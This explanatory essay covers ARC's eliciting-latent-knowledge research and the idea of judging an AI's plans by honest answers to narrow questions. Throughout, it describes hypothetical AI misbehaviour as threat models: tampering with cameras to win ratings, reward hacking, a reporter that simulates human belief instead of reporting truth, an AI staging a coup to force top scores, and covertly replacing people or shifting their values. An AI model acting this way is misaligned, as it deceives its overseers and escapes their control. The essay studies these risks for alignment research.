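# Narrow elicitation: judging an AI's actions by its answers to a limited set of questions

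## The problem: a predicted future that looks good and is not

Narrow elicitation is a proposal in AI safety for deciding when a powerful AI system may act. People ask the system a limited set of plain questions about what a planned action would bring about, such as whether a camera would show what is really in the room, and use the answers to allow or refuse the action. They do not try to follow the system's reasoning. Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed the idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation that Paul Christiano founded. Most of the report deals with how to train an AI to answer honestly. It also claims, mainly in its appendices, that there is a good chance people could use even a very capable AI safely if they had honest answers to plain questions and nothing more. The question here is whether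 that is right, or whether people would also have to understand how the AI reasons.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building is full of sensors and of machinery that can combine in complicated ways to stop a thief. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery against a sophisticated robbery, so an AI operates it.

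The core of this AI is the predictor. It takes what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the building could take, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch the forecast videos and give a good rating if the diamond is on its pedestal at the end. Another model learns to imitate these ratings, and a search tries many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast gets the best rating from that model.

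Some of the sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are not. The design is attractive because the owner can judge the result of a plan that he could never have thought of or checked step by step.

The search looks for the sequence of actions *a* that maximizes *R(P(o, a))*, where *o* is what the camera has shown, *P(o, a)* is the video that the predictor forecasts, and *R* is the rating given to that video. The score depends on the diamond only through the predicted video. So a sequence that keeps the diamond safe can get exactly the same score as one that loses the diamond but feeds the camera a false image.

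Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for lay readers, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The AI may be clever enough to stop any thief, but that makes no difference, because it gets the same rating for letting the thief tape up the photograph as for catching him at the door.

Tampering can also produce a staged picture that looks better than any future the AI could really bring about, in which case a search for good-looking videos selects tampering. Christiano described this case in an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, and sketched how it might happen. The AI changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that no human reviewer would recognise, then sends an email that looks harmless but enlists an outside attacker.

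He thought at the time that something like this was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain. By 2026, in *returning to arc*, he mentioned in passing a model that tries to get reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This resembles the SmartVault only loosely, since a language model working on a task has no separate predictor whose videos people rate. But Christiano and colleagues hold that the problem applies almost unchanged to any system that has acquired knowledge through gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors.

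Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras and have them monitor each other, but they don't want to rely on this. It may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from his own security system. Another option is to refuse to build any AI that selects plans people cannot follow. They answer that if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will have strong reasons to build them anyway. That shows that abstaining is hard, but it gives no reason yet to think that asking questions would work.

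### What the predictor "knows"

We might hope to learn about tampering by asking the predictor questions, because a predictor that gets the camera's picture right must take the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations. Once someone tampers with the camera, the picture depends on what they have arranged instead of on the room. A predictor that missed the tampering would still predict a picture of the room, and would be wrong.

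Suppose a robber hangs a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has gone. A predictor that forecasts the rip must be tracking the screen. Something similar happens on a small scale in any model that forecasts video. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano points out that such a model may infer the positions and velocities of objects to get the next frame right.

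This is the sense in which Christiano and colleagues write that the predictor "knows" of the tampering. They put the word in quotation marks and have no formal definition of it, but they give signs that together make it hard to refuse. The fact concerns something in the world with observable effects, some feature of the AI's computation reliably goes along with that fact, and the AI's forecasts are good because it does. The last sign matters because a predictor that forecast a diamond every time would also be right about the tampered camera, but only by luck, since nothing in its computation would track tampering. For doubtful cases they rely on human judgement, and they argue that the failures they can currently construct are not doubtful.

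Latent knowledge is what the predictor has worked out about the world that does not show in its normal output. The SmartVault's normal output is a video, and the video shows a diamond. Whether knowledge is latent depends on who is asking. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit and describes a drone that streams its camera picture and laser distance measurements to a human operator. The operator has all the data that the AI has but cannot interpret a cloud of laser points, so the shapes of the objects around the drone remain latent for him, while the AI may have a very good idea of them. The problem of training an AI to report such things honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), after the report.

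### What one answer changes

Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output (or "head") on the same network, and train it to answer people's questions using the predictor's latent knowledge. Three action sequences, for example, might all have forecast videos that end with a diamond on the pedestal.

| What would really happen | Rating from the video alone | "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" | Rating with the answer |
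|---|---|---|---|
| The building stops the thief | Good | Yes | Good |
| The thief takes the diamond and the camera receives a false image | Good | No | Bad |
| The thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake | Good | No | Bad |

A "No" is enough for the owner to mark the plan down, even if he does not learn why the camera showed a false image. The cause might have been a photograph on the lens or a fault in the software, and he may be unable to understand the explanation even if someone gave it to him. Since the search follows the ratings, it stops favouring such plans, and the owner still benefits from an AI that can find defences he could not understand.

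He has to pick his questions carefully. If he asked only "Is the camera showing what is really in the room?", he would catch the second plan but miss the third, in which a working camera shows a fake.

### Two reporters that look alike

All of this assumes that the reporter answers honestly. But people can only train a reporter on questions they can confidently answer themselves, and two very different reporters could do equally well on those questions.

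A direct translator puts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor records what is at each point in space, while the owner thinks in terms like "inside the SmartVault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among these points and checks which of the owner's descriptions fits its location. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

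A human simulator answers questions by predicting what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. It uses no other information from the predictor.

If a weak AI runs the building and tampers with the camera so clumsily that anyone can see it, both reporters correctly say that the picture can't be trusted. A much stronger AI could exploit a property of transistors that no human physicist knows about, corrupting the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous. The direct translator would then report that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator would report that it is safe, because a person watching the video would suspect nothing.

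Friedl and colleagues have a less exotic pair of cases. An AI learns to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, from labels that a human engineer supplies, and every label happens to be right. The AI may have learned to say whether code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think of it. Nobody can tell which until it meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. (They prefer the name "evaluation simulator", since the checker need not be a human being. The older pair of terms is still current, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which applies it to language models.)

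If the reporter is a human simulator, asking it questions doesn't help the owner. Its answers contain only what he would have concluded from the video, so the ratings go back to what they were and the search again favors tampering. Training may produce either kind of reporter, since both can answer every training question correctly.

### Would honest answers be enough?

Even with a direct translator, people would still have to choose which questions to ask. This looks easy in the SmartVault example because the owner cares about one object and can name it. A general-purpose AI would affect nearly everything people care about for years, partly by methods they have no words for.

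Christiano and colleagues imagine AIs building a complicated factory in Tanzania, which might turn out to be making tiny drones to kill everyone. People may have no hope of following the engineering, but they can still ask what the factory makes, and an honest answer would be very useful. The case for narrow elicitation depends on whether a list of such questions could cover every way a plan might go badly, which is less obvious. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not settled the matter. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers describes the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem, and includes it in the part of the agenda that ARC has most neglected.

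### Reasoning from the worst case

ARC's standard of proof is unusual. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the training goes wrong, including how the predictor works inside and what bad reporter the training might produce. The builder can try to show that this story contradicts itself or is implausible. If that fails, the proposal is rejected, even if the breaker's world is unlikely. The human simulator was the breaker's reply in the first round, when the builder made the obvious proposal to train the reporter on easy questions and hope it would also do well on hard ones.

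The breaker sometimes loses. Christiano once told a failure story about an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, then realised that the simulation would have to include the computer it was running on, which is impossible. He dropped that version, but a less extreme one survived.

Christiano sets such a demanding standard because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards and leave too little time to find another. In 2026 he put the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. Working on paper is also quick, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Critics object that no real neural network resembles the tidy reasoners in these stories. Christiano replies that he is sceptical of any method that is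 supposed to cope with complicated reasoning but cannot cope with simple reasoning. That seems a fair reply to the objection, but he also tentatively gave even odds that theory would yield no big insights and only experiments would matter. When ARC's researchers write that a method fails, they mean that they can describe a coherent case in which it would fail, not necessarily that they have seen it fail.

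The breaker is also restricted to counterexamples in which the AI's answer is unambiguously wrong, the AI understands the question, and the AI's own predictions show that it had the right answer available. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake makes a good counterexample. If someone instead replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond had been stolen, and the breaker would need a clearer case.

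## What makes a question narrow

Christiano and colleagues call a question narrow if it already means something to the person asking it and its right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. The asker does not need that understanding. The owner of the vault may not know whether thieves have swapped his diamond for a fake, but he knows what it would mean for the diamond to be gone, so he can ask about it and use the answer without first learning a new concept.

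The Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways of training an AI to answer such questions, and specified in its summary of the task that the model must know the right answer. If a thief has fooled the AI along with everyone else, it will answer wrongly, but it isn't hiding anything.

Narrow elicitation means getting honest answers only to narrow questions, which don't require new concepts or value judgements. Ambitious elicitation would also get honest answers to questions that do, such as "How good are the consequences of this action?" Suppose an action would eventually fill the world with some alien form of life. People would have to decide whether that life has moral value, and Christiano and colleagues think people may not yet have the concepts to do so. Even an AI that knew every physical fact about the creatures might be unable to answer in terms humans understand.

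Researchers differ on how wide a range of questions a method should answer. Abram Demski, in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), wants a method that could extract everything people might want to know, possibly including mathematical facts, which might be relevant to why a plan is bad. He quotes John Wentworth, who concentrates on a single question, whether there is a screen in front of the camera. Wentworth thinks that getting answers to questions in ordinary language is harder than the rest of the problem. Christiano and colleagues fall between the two, wanting answers in ordinary language to any question that is plain enough. They set aside what happens to human concepts when the world changes so much that the old words no longer fit.

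Narrow questions are also about the outside world rather than the AI's intentions. For example, "Will this factory make drones?" can be a narrow question. People understand well enough what it means for a camera to show what is in a room, but it is much less clear what would have to be true of a neural network for "yes" to be the correct answer to "Are you trying to deceive us?"

People also don't have to understand the rest of the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. In an easy case, they might find one neuron that tracks whether there is a diamond in the room and look at it. In a hard case, the familiar idea of a diamond might correspond to a messy computation more complicated than the whole predictor. Narrow elicitation would still have to deal with that computation, and Christiano and colleagues regard the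 two approaches as very closely related. But narrow elicitation only has to translate the words that people use in their questions. Christiano and colleagues even consider training a reporter to answer one fixed question, since a single answer that people could trust would help them check a more general reporter.

### Why the people on camera look safe

Suppose a powerful AI is running things, and the forecast footage shows people living the kind of lives they want. The natural explanation is that the AI met their needs and kept them safe, so they went on living normally and working cameras recorded it. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage:

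- The data in the archive may not come from the camera.
- The light sensors in the camera may have failed.
- The camera may work but point at a moving picture of a person.
- The figures in front of it may be machines built to look human.
- They may be real people, but actors trained to seem happy.
- They may be the original people, but with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

In all of these cases, somebody had to do extra work to make things look normal. A moving picture could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their business only because someone worked to make it do so. If someone else controlled a person's neurons, she could behave in many different ways, and would behave like her old self only if the controller imitated her.

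It often helps to ask why something looks as it does. Suppose the woman on camera looks the same as the woman who was there yesterday. Normally this is because she is the same woman and people don't change much in a day, but someone might have kidnapped her and put a double in her place. Honest answers have to let people tell these two histories apart, so the AI must not give the normal explanation when the woman has been replaced.

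The AI's answer does not have to describe the kidnapping, which may involve technology that nobody has heard of. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance", where "chance" covers everything that the asker does not model and treats as noise. "Something beyond your understanding happened" might be a better answer, but they think the difference matters little.

This is an odd standard of honesty, because kidnappers act deliberately. It works because the asker already believes there is a good reason why a person looks the same on two successive days. When he hears that it was chance, he learns that his reason is false and can turn the plan down. If the AI had to give the real cause, it might first have to teach him new concepts, and the question would no longer be narrow. But "by chance" will not alarm anyone who already expected chance, so the standard can miss harms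 that look like chance.

### Four border cases

In their first border case, Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in Bob's brain. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". The machines caused him to say it by altering the electric field around a neuron. If someone asks the AI why Bob said "7", "randomness" is an acceptable answer. People have no better explanation for a number picked at random, and they know as little about the detailed chemistry of neurons as they do about the machines.

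Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time people do have an explanation, which is that he knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. The explanation refers to a real mechanism in his brain, the one he usually uses to recall facts, even if nobody knows how it works. If someone had removed that part of his brain, and a machine now worked out the answer and made him say it, it would be clearly wrong to say that Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it in school.

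There are machines in Bob's head both times, so an answer can't be wrong just because something strange is present. It is wrong when it affirms an ordinary explanation that is no longer true. For the same reason, narrow questions would expose the last item in the list of false histories, the control of someone's neurons, where it has replaced a process that people have some idea of, such as remembering a fact, but not where people saw only noise to begin with.

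An AI might describe the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, while people think of solid objects that persist. If someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?", the AI should say yes, even if nothing in its own description stays the same from one minute to the next, because "it is the same chair" is how the person explains why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05.

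If someone secretly replaced the chair with a carefully matched one at 7:05, it would be false to say "It is the same chair, and it looks the same because nothing has happened to it", even if the swap relied on principles that no human understands. If someone instead replaced the chair one small piece at a time during that minute, people might disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would still be false to say that nothing has happened to it.

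Christiano and colleagues take this approach to the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks people replace one by one until none of the original wood is left. They care more about why the ship looks the same than about whether it is the same ship. Why it looks the same has a plain answer: the people who repaired it chose parts that resembled the old ones. Similarly, if someone replaces a diamond's atoms over many years, the owner can ask whether anyone has been replacing parts of it.

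A harder case arises when the asker's concept is mistaken. Suppose people believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes the flu, while the AI knows about viruses. Narrow elicitation does not require the AI to teach them about germs. Now suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively like the answer to be yes, because something real produces the pattern of illness that people explain by miasma. If a terrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the answer should be no, even though the pattern might look the same.

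They hold this view loosely. They would never accept a case about miasma as proof that a training method had failed, because people's idea of miasma is too thin to support unambiguous statements, and they think that deciding what the AI ought to answer is a job for philosophy more than for machine learning. The case shows that a question may be less narrow than it seems to the person asking it. People who believed in miasma would have thought "Was there miasma at the party?" was a plain question. We can't be sure that none of our own words are like that, although "diamond" and "camera" are much less likely to be than "healthy" or "happy".

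The last case is a strawberry on a plate. If people ask an AI to make one from scratch, "Is that really a strawberry?" may have no clear answer, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. Christiano and colleagues expect the AI to give a clear answer about where the object came from, but not to settle whether it is a strawberry. If the AI assembled it by methods unknown to people, it can say that the atoms came together at random or that something happened that people could not understand, but it must not say that someone picked it from a strawberry plant.

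If the strawberry came from a plant, people can then ask whether that plant was ordinary or something the AI built with the right DNA. An ordinary plant grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual and is therefore undoubtedly ordinary. These questions about origins avoid having to define a strawberry, but they only identify what is abnormal. A good artificial strawberry would fail the test along with a poisonous one, so people would still have to find out whether a strawberry that failed was harmful.

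### Showing that the AI knew better

A false answer doesn't necessarily show that the AI concealed anything. Christiano and colleagues give a detailed list of signs that an AI knew a better answer than the one it gave. The robber's fake screen, which tears long after the theft, makes a good test. The owner asks whether the diamond is on its pedestal at a moment between the theft and the tear, and the reporter says "Yes".

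| What should hold | In this case |
|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the real world, here and in the relevant training examples | It is about where the diamond is |
| The two answers are very different | "Yes" and "No" leave no room for a near miss |
| The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand | A pedestal with no diamond on it looks empty if nothing blocks the view |
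| The AI understands how people use the words, and would answer correctly where they could judge for themselves | It can predict what people would say about diamonds and pedestals, even in imaginary cases |
| The best forecast depends on the fact | What shows through the tear depends on whether the diamond is still there |
| Something in the AI's computation reliably goes along with the fact, and its forecasts are better because of this | The predictor keeps track of the missing diamond until the tear |
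| On this occasion the forecast does much better than it would have done if the AI's answer had been true | It forecasts an empty pedestal behind the tear, and would have been wrong if the diamond had been there |

The case meets every condition, so there is a strong argument that the AI knew the diamond was gone. Christiano and colleagues use the conditions to judge invented cases, where they can stipulate what happens inside the predictor. They do not claim that knowledge always requires all of the conditions, and they say they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary situation.

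The last condition is harder to meet if the screen never tears. The camera then shows a diamond whether or not there is one behind the screen, so the forecast would have been just as good if "Yes" had been true. Asking "Is the camera showing what is really in the room?" avoids this problem. Since the diamond is gone, an accurate camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and the forecast of a diamond would have failed. On a strict reading, then, a perfect deception could leave good evidence that the AI knows about the screen but weaker evidence that it knows about the diamond. This doesn't necessarily defeat the criteria, which refer only to "some kind of counterfactual", but it is a reason to ask about possible deceptions as well as about the thing people want to protect.

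Deciding which counterfactual to use is an old difficulty in the theory of knowledge. Demski proposes to start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, on which someone knows a thing if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Suppose a predictor sees somebody push over the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere. It surely knows that the last domino will fall. But if we test this by imagining that someone holds up the last domino, the predictor, which has seen only the first one, would still expect the last to fall. It would fail Nozick's third condition, and we would have to say that it did not know.

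Demski therefore suggests using conditional probabilities, which means checking how often the predictor expects the last domino to fall in situations where it stays up. The predictor does well on this test because in most of those situations nobody pushed the first domino. For a reporter, the test is how strongly what it says correlates with what is true. Demski argues that a high correlation is all people need to trust the reporter, but adds that the correlation has to last once the system is in use. The human simulator shows why a good record in training is not enough, since its own could be perfect.

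### Whether "Are the people safe?" is narrow

A person who labels training examples may give a wrong answer because she lacks a fact. For example, she watches the video, does not notice the screen and records that the diamond is there. She would have answered differently if she had known everything that happened. But sometimes she could know all of that and still need to make a further judgement before she could answer. If machines had gradually taken over most of a man's brain, she might not be able to tell from a complete list of the changes whether he was still alive.

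A question is narrow if someone who understood everything that was going on would have no doubt about the answer. Such a person would know whether the diamond is on the pedestal, but could still have a great deal of doubt about whether a distant future is a good one. It is harder to say whether "Are the people safe?" is narrow. That question matters more than the one about the diamond, because it is the kind people would most want to ask a powerful AI.

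Christiano and colleagues count the question of whether people are "alive, healthy, happy, etc." as narrow. They argue that in a world that is going well, nobody needs borderline cases or unfamiliar concepts to see that people are safe, and that once the answer has become unclear, something has already gone wrong. They conclude that the AI does not have to give correct answers in unclear cases.

That conclusion seems too quick. If the AI is allowed to answer either way when a case is unclear, it could say "Yes, they are safe" about people who are barely recognisable as alive, and the owner would hear the same "Yes" as when they are clearly safe. He needs some way to find out that the case is unclear. The reply about the chair is probably the best one. He can ask why the people look well, and the AI cannot truthfully answer that they are ordinary people who have gone on living as they did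 yesterday. But this works only if unclear cases have abnormal histories, and some don't. Hospitals have always had patients in deep comas that no AI caused.

"Safe" also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Suppose everyone in a town below a dam agrees that the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing this year. One resident may call the town safe while another moves away. The AI could tell them the probability, but a plain yes or no would decide for them how much risk is acceptable.

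*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a puzzle. Suppose an AI learns from a limited set of human answers to objective questions, then correctly applies human concepts to situations nobody had labelled. If doing so requires understanding human values, it is unclear where the AI learned about them, since the people who built the training set deliberately kept to objective matters. The puzzle doesn't arise for "on the pedestal", because nobody needs to know what people value to find a diamond. It may arise for "safe", since even a perfect record on plain cases might not determine how the word applies to the man with machines in his brain or to the town below the dam.

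It is therefore better to break "Are they safe?" into narrower questions. Are these the same people who were here last year? Do they have enough to eat? Has anyone altered their brains? How likely is the dam to fail this year? Each of these is much closer to the question about the diamond, although "altered" would need to be defined with some care. People would still have to choose which questions to ask and decide how much danger is too much.

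## The argument that narrow answers are enough

For Christiano and colleagues, steering a powerful AI towards a good future is much like guarding the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can work out later what they want from the future. Until then they only need plain facts about their own safety. Written out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI can foresee the consequences that matter.
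2. It answers narrow questions about those consequences honestly.
3. Every route to disaster changes the answer to some narrow question that people ask.
4. In a good future, whether people are safe is never a borderline matter, so an unclear answer is itself a warning.
5. Questions about what is ultimately good can wait for wiser people in the future.

If all five are true, people can refuse every plan that gets a bad or unclear answer, and no plan they accept will end in disaster.

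Christiano and colleagues don't set the argument out like this or state all of its premises. They state premises 4 and 5 outright and take premise 2 for granted at this point. They come close to premise 1 when they require the AI to be as smart as any unaligned AI it competes with, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's. They never state premise 3, but the argument fails without it, because an AI could foresee a disaster and answer every question honestly, and people would still approve the plan if none of their questions touched on what was wrong with it. They also describe an exception to premise 3, a slow shift in people's values, so they could accept only a weaker version of it.

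### What people would do with the answers

In Christiano's simple account of how ARC would use the answers, ARC hopes to train an AI on how much people like the actions it proposes. Developers already train language models in much this way through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training adjusts the model to get better ratings. If the raters knew everything the AI knew, ARC's plan would just be RLHF. Where the AI understands something they don't, the raters would get the missing facts from it before giving a rating. For example, a rater who learned that the factory in Tanzania makes killer drones would give its design a lower rating.

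Christiano and colleagues also give a deliberately silly example, an AI called Cakey that trains by baking cakes and getting a score from 1 to 10 for taste. Once Cakey is smart enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever.

Christiano and colleagues would like to have Cakey's skill without the coup. Their rough plan is to search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistance bake equally good cakes. The most useful instructions might be opaque, such as "Run this physics simulation, it's great", so the person would need to elicit latent knowledge to find out what in the simulation corresponds to people being alive. The person could then score predicted futures by whether people stay safe and keep their options open, and a new AI would learn from those scores. Christiano and colleagues think that eliciting the knowledge is much of the plan's difficulty,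 and that the person doing the scoring would need only "very mundane and unambiguous facts", such as whether somebody forced the tasters to say 10.

Proponents admit that even perfect narrow elicitation would leave a risk. An AI could learn to behave well while people are scoring it and then behave catastrophically once they put it to use. So the claim that narrow answers are enough applies only to the scoring. Honest answers could ensure that people reward the right actions during training, but the AI might not keep choosing those actions afterward.

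### Judging plans that nobody can follow

A well-known objection is that people can't judge a very capable AI's plans at all. It comes from Yudkowsky (2022), *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting powerful AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a later edition on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI smarter than people will consider options they would never think of, and that the final effects of its actions will depend on the real world, which nobody fully understands. It concludes that people can't tell from the AI's output whether the consequences will be good. It adds that if people could work out all the effects of a plan beforehand, the AI that made it would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

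Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that emails some DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that eventually kill everyone. Someone who read the email beforehand would have no idea what the sequences were for.

Christiano and colleagues can accept nearly all of this, since their SmartVault already uses plans that its owner can't understand. They argue that people don't have to work out the consequences because the predictor has already done so. To correctly forecast the picture from a tampered camera, it must have taken the tampering into account. In Yudkowsky's example, people would ask whether the person with the beaker, and everyone else, will be alive in a year, instead of trying to understand the proteins.

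The disagreement is then about whether people could trust the answer. MIRI also lists the problem that nobody knows how to train an AI to aim at particular things in the world rather than at what its sensors and rewards register. Training an honest reporter poses a similar problem, because the reporter has to describe the diamond itself and not the picture of it. This is a serious objection to premise 2, that the answers are honest, but it is not a reason to think people would need answers to deeper questions.

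Yudkowsky's own standard for success is very low. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some huge engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The question "How likely is this plan to kill more than a billion people?" is about as narrow as a question about the future can be. If he could trust the answer, he could meet his standard without settling any difficult question about human values.

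Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubts that people could keep reading what the AI knows. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI rapidly becomes capable in many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training fails to carry over. Much of its new ability might not come from gradient descent, just as people owe most of their technology to culture rather than to their genes.

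Soares compares the reporter to a researcher who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. She learns to decode what they see, and her methods keep working as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and her methods for decoding vision reveal little about its thoughts on topology. A reporter might fail just as suddenly. A reporter that kept up would have to be very capable itself, and people would need some way to keep it honest through the same change. Soares concludes that the plan mostly assumes that the hard problem is already solved.

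He warned that he was probably misunderstanding the plans he discussed, and he did get part of this one wrong. He described a reporter that raises the alarm when the AI starts to contemplate deception, whereas ARC wants to ask about things like cameras and factories. His worry about the scanner doesn't depend on that mistake. Christiano replied that the reporter would learn alongside the AI, updating at each step of training, so it would not have to decode a finished alien mind from outside. He agreed that an AI might also gain abilities in other ways, such as by running its own search for better ideas. He thought some of these were real problems but saw none that ruled the approach out, and he asked for a concrete example of a computation that would defeat it.

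Without such an example, it is hard to say how much weight the objection should carry. But it does show that ARC's reply to Yudkowsky depends on a condition: even if the AI as a whole holds the missing facts, they help people only if the reporter can read them when someone asks.

### What the AI does not foresee

The forum post *Is ELK enough?* includes cases in which an AI with an honest reporter gives a false or useless answer because it doesn't know something about the world. A commenter replied that an AI can't turn against people by using a fact it doesn't know.

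That is a good reply about betrayal, but it doesn't cover accidents. Suppose an AI recommends a new lining for water pipes, which will release a poison after thirty years through a reaction that nobody has discovered. Asked whether the water will be safe, the AI honestly says yes. The disaster is bad luck, because the search doesn't tend to favour this lining because of the poison, in the way that it favours tampering because of the false image. But an AI's forecasts are most likely to be wrong about things that nobody has tried before, and people would want a powerful AI precisely because it comes up with such things.

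The reply also doesn't help if someone else knows what the AI doesn't. Christiano and colleagues accept that an AI unaware that an adversary might exist can't defend anyone against one. They think the AI would more likely understand in general terms that an adversary exists and what it might be trying to do, but be unable to work out its particular moves. It could then tell people that an attack was likely but not what the attack would be.

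This is why they compare the AI with its competitors instead of asking it to foresee everything. The AI has to keep people safe, gain influence that they can use later, and understand that they would be unhappy to end up powerless. It doesn't have to predict in detail what they will think in the distant future. If no AI can influence the far future, it doesn't matter that this one can't either. Premise 1 is much more plausible in this form, but it now depends on who else has a powerful AI, because people whose AI had fallen a year behind a hostile one could get honest answers and still lose.

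Small probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose the AI thinks a plan has a 1 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and someone asks, "Will this plan end in disaster?" If it has to say yes or no, "No" is clearly the better answer. But routinely approving such plans would be a terrible policy, even though each answer is reasonable. If people approve a hundred such plans and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

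People should therefore ask how likely a disaster is. But a single outcome seldom shows that a probability was wrong. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem for training. If the reporter gives the diamond a 10 per cent chance of staying in the room and it stays, it is unclear whether that was a worse answer than 90 per cent. In a more detailed version of their design, the predictor draws one possible future at a time, and the reporter answers questions about that future only. In each future, the diamond is either in the room or not, so the question is still narrow, and people can estimate the probability by drawing many futures and counting how often the diamond stays.

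This works well for a disaster with a 1 per cent chance. But if the chance is 1 in 10,000, a thousand draws will contain no disaster about 90 per cent of the time. People would need tens of thousands of draws, or a way to look for the bad futures directly.

### Four plans and two questions

To see what premise 3 requires, suppose that an AI is choosing how to run a town, and that people score each plan from 0 to 1 by how good the forecast footage looks. It has four plans:

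- Plan A really does look after the people. It scores 0.90, because the footage of real life includes some quarrels and bad weather.
- Plan B tampers with the camera, which shows a perfect town. It scores 0.99.
- Plan C replaces the people with cheerful doubles in front of a working camera. It scores 0.97.
- Plan D keeps the same people but slowly shifts their values until they are content with whatever the AI provides. It scores 0.95.

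The AI picks the plan with the best score among those that people haven't refused.

| What people ask | Plans they refuse | Plan the AI picks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | B |
| "Is the camera showing what is really there?" | B | C |
| That, and "Are these the people who lived here last year?" | B and C | D |

Both questions are good, and the AI answers both honestly, but it never picks plan A. It would pick plan A only if people had a reason to refuse every plan that looks better. If they miss even one of those plans, the search will find it.

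The questions may still have done some good, because the people are at least alive under plan D and might not be under plan B. If plan A had scored 0.96, the two questions would have been enough, so people could make the problem easier by not insisting on perfect footage. But a stronger search would probably also find more bad plans that scored above 0.96.

Asking questions can't help if there is no acceptable plan to find. Christiano and colleagues assume that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI pursues complicated plans on their behalf. If they are wrong about that, even people with a perfect list of questions would reject every plan.

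Premise 3 is also stronger than it may look, because it requires a list of questions that people can write before they know which disaster to worry about. It would be easier to believe that each disaster has some question that would expose it. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases that each seem to have such a question, but it suggests that there may be a great many cases.

The best reason to think they could write such a list comes from ARC's interest in why things look normal. There are endless ways to fake a happy town, but the ordinary explanation for the footage has only a few parts: the recording comes from the camera, the camera works and points at the street, and the people in the street live there and are behaving as they usually do. If people ask about each part, they don't have to imagine every way it could be false. A fairly short list could then catch plans B and C, along with many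 similar plans that nobody has thought of.

It would not catch plan D, where each change of mind may seem to have an ordinary cause. Christiano and colleagues propose to deal with such plans by other means. It would also miss a plan in which the AI takes good care of the town while gaining control of every bank and power station elsewhere. "Who can shut down the power stations?" is a narrow question, but nothing in the footage of the town would prompt anyone to ask it. So premise 3 is fairly convincing for disasters that somebody has to disguise in the footage, but much less convincing for other disasters.

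### Strange futures that people chose

According to premise 4, once it is unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. This is much easier to believe about tomorrow than about the next century, when people may have chosen to live in ways that would look very strange today.

For example, a group of travellers might decide to spend sixty years frozen on the way to another star. They would have no heartbeat, but the ship could revive them at the end, so it is unclear whether they would be alive during the journey. Or a woman with a brain disease might ask her doctors to replace each failing part with a device, until nobody could be sure whether she had survived. If an unclear answer were always a reason to refuse, people would have to refuse both plans.

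Asking about the history doesn't settle it, because neither history is ordinary. People could sensibly ask whether the travellers and the woman chose what happened to them, but the people under plan D would also choose whatever the AI wanted. Their consent is reassuring only if those asking already have a way to rule out manipulation.

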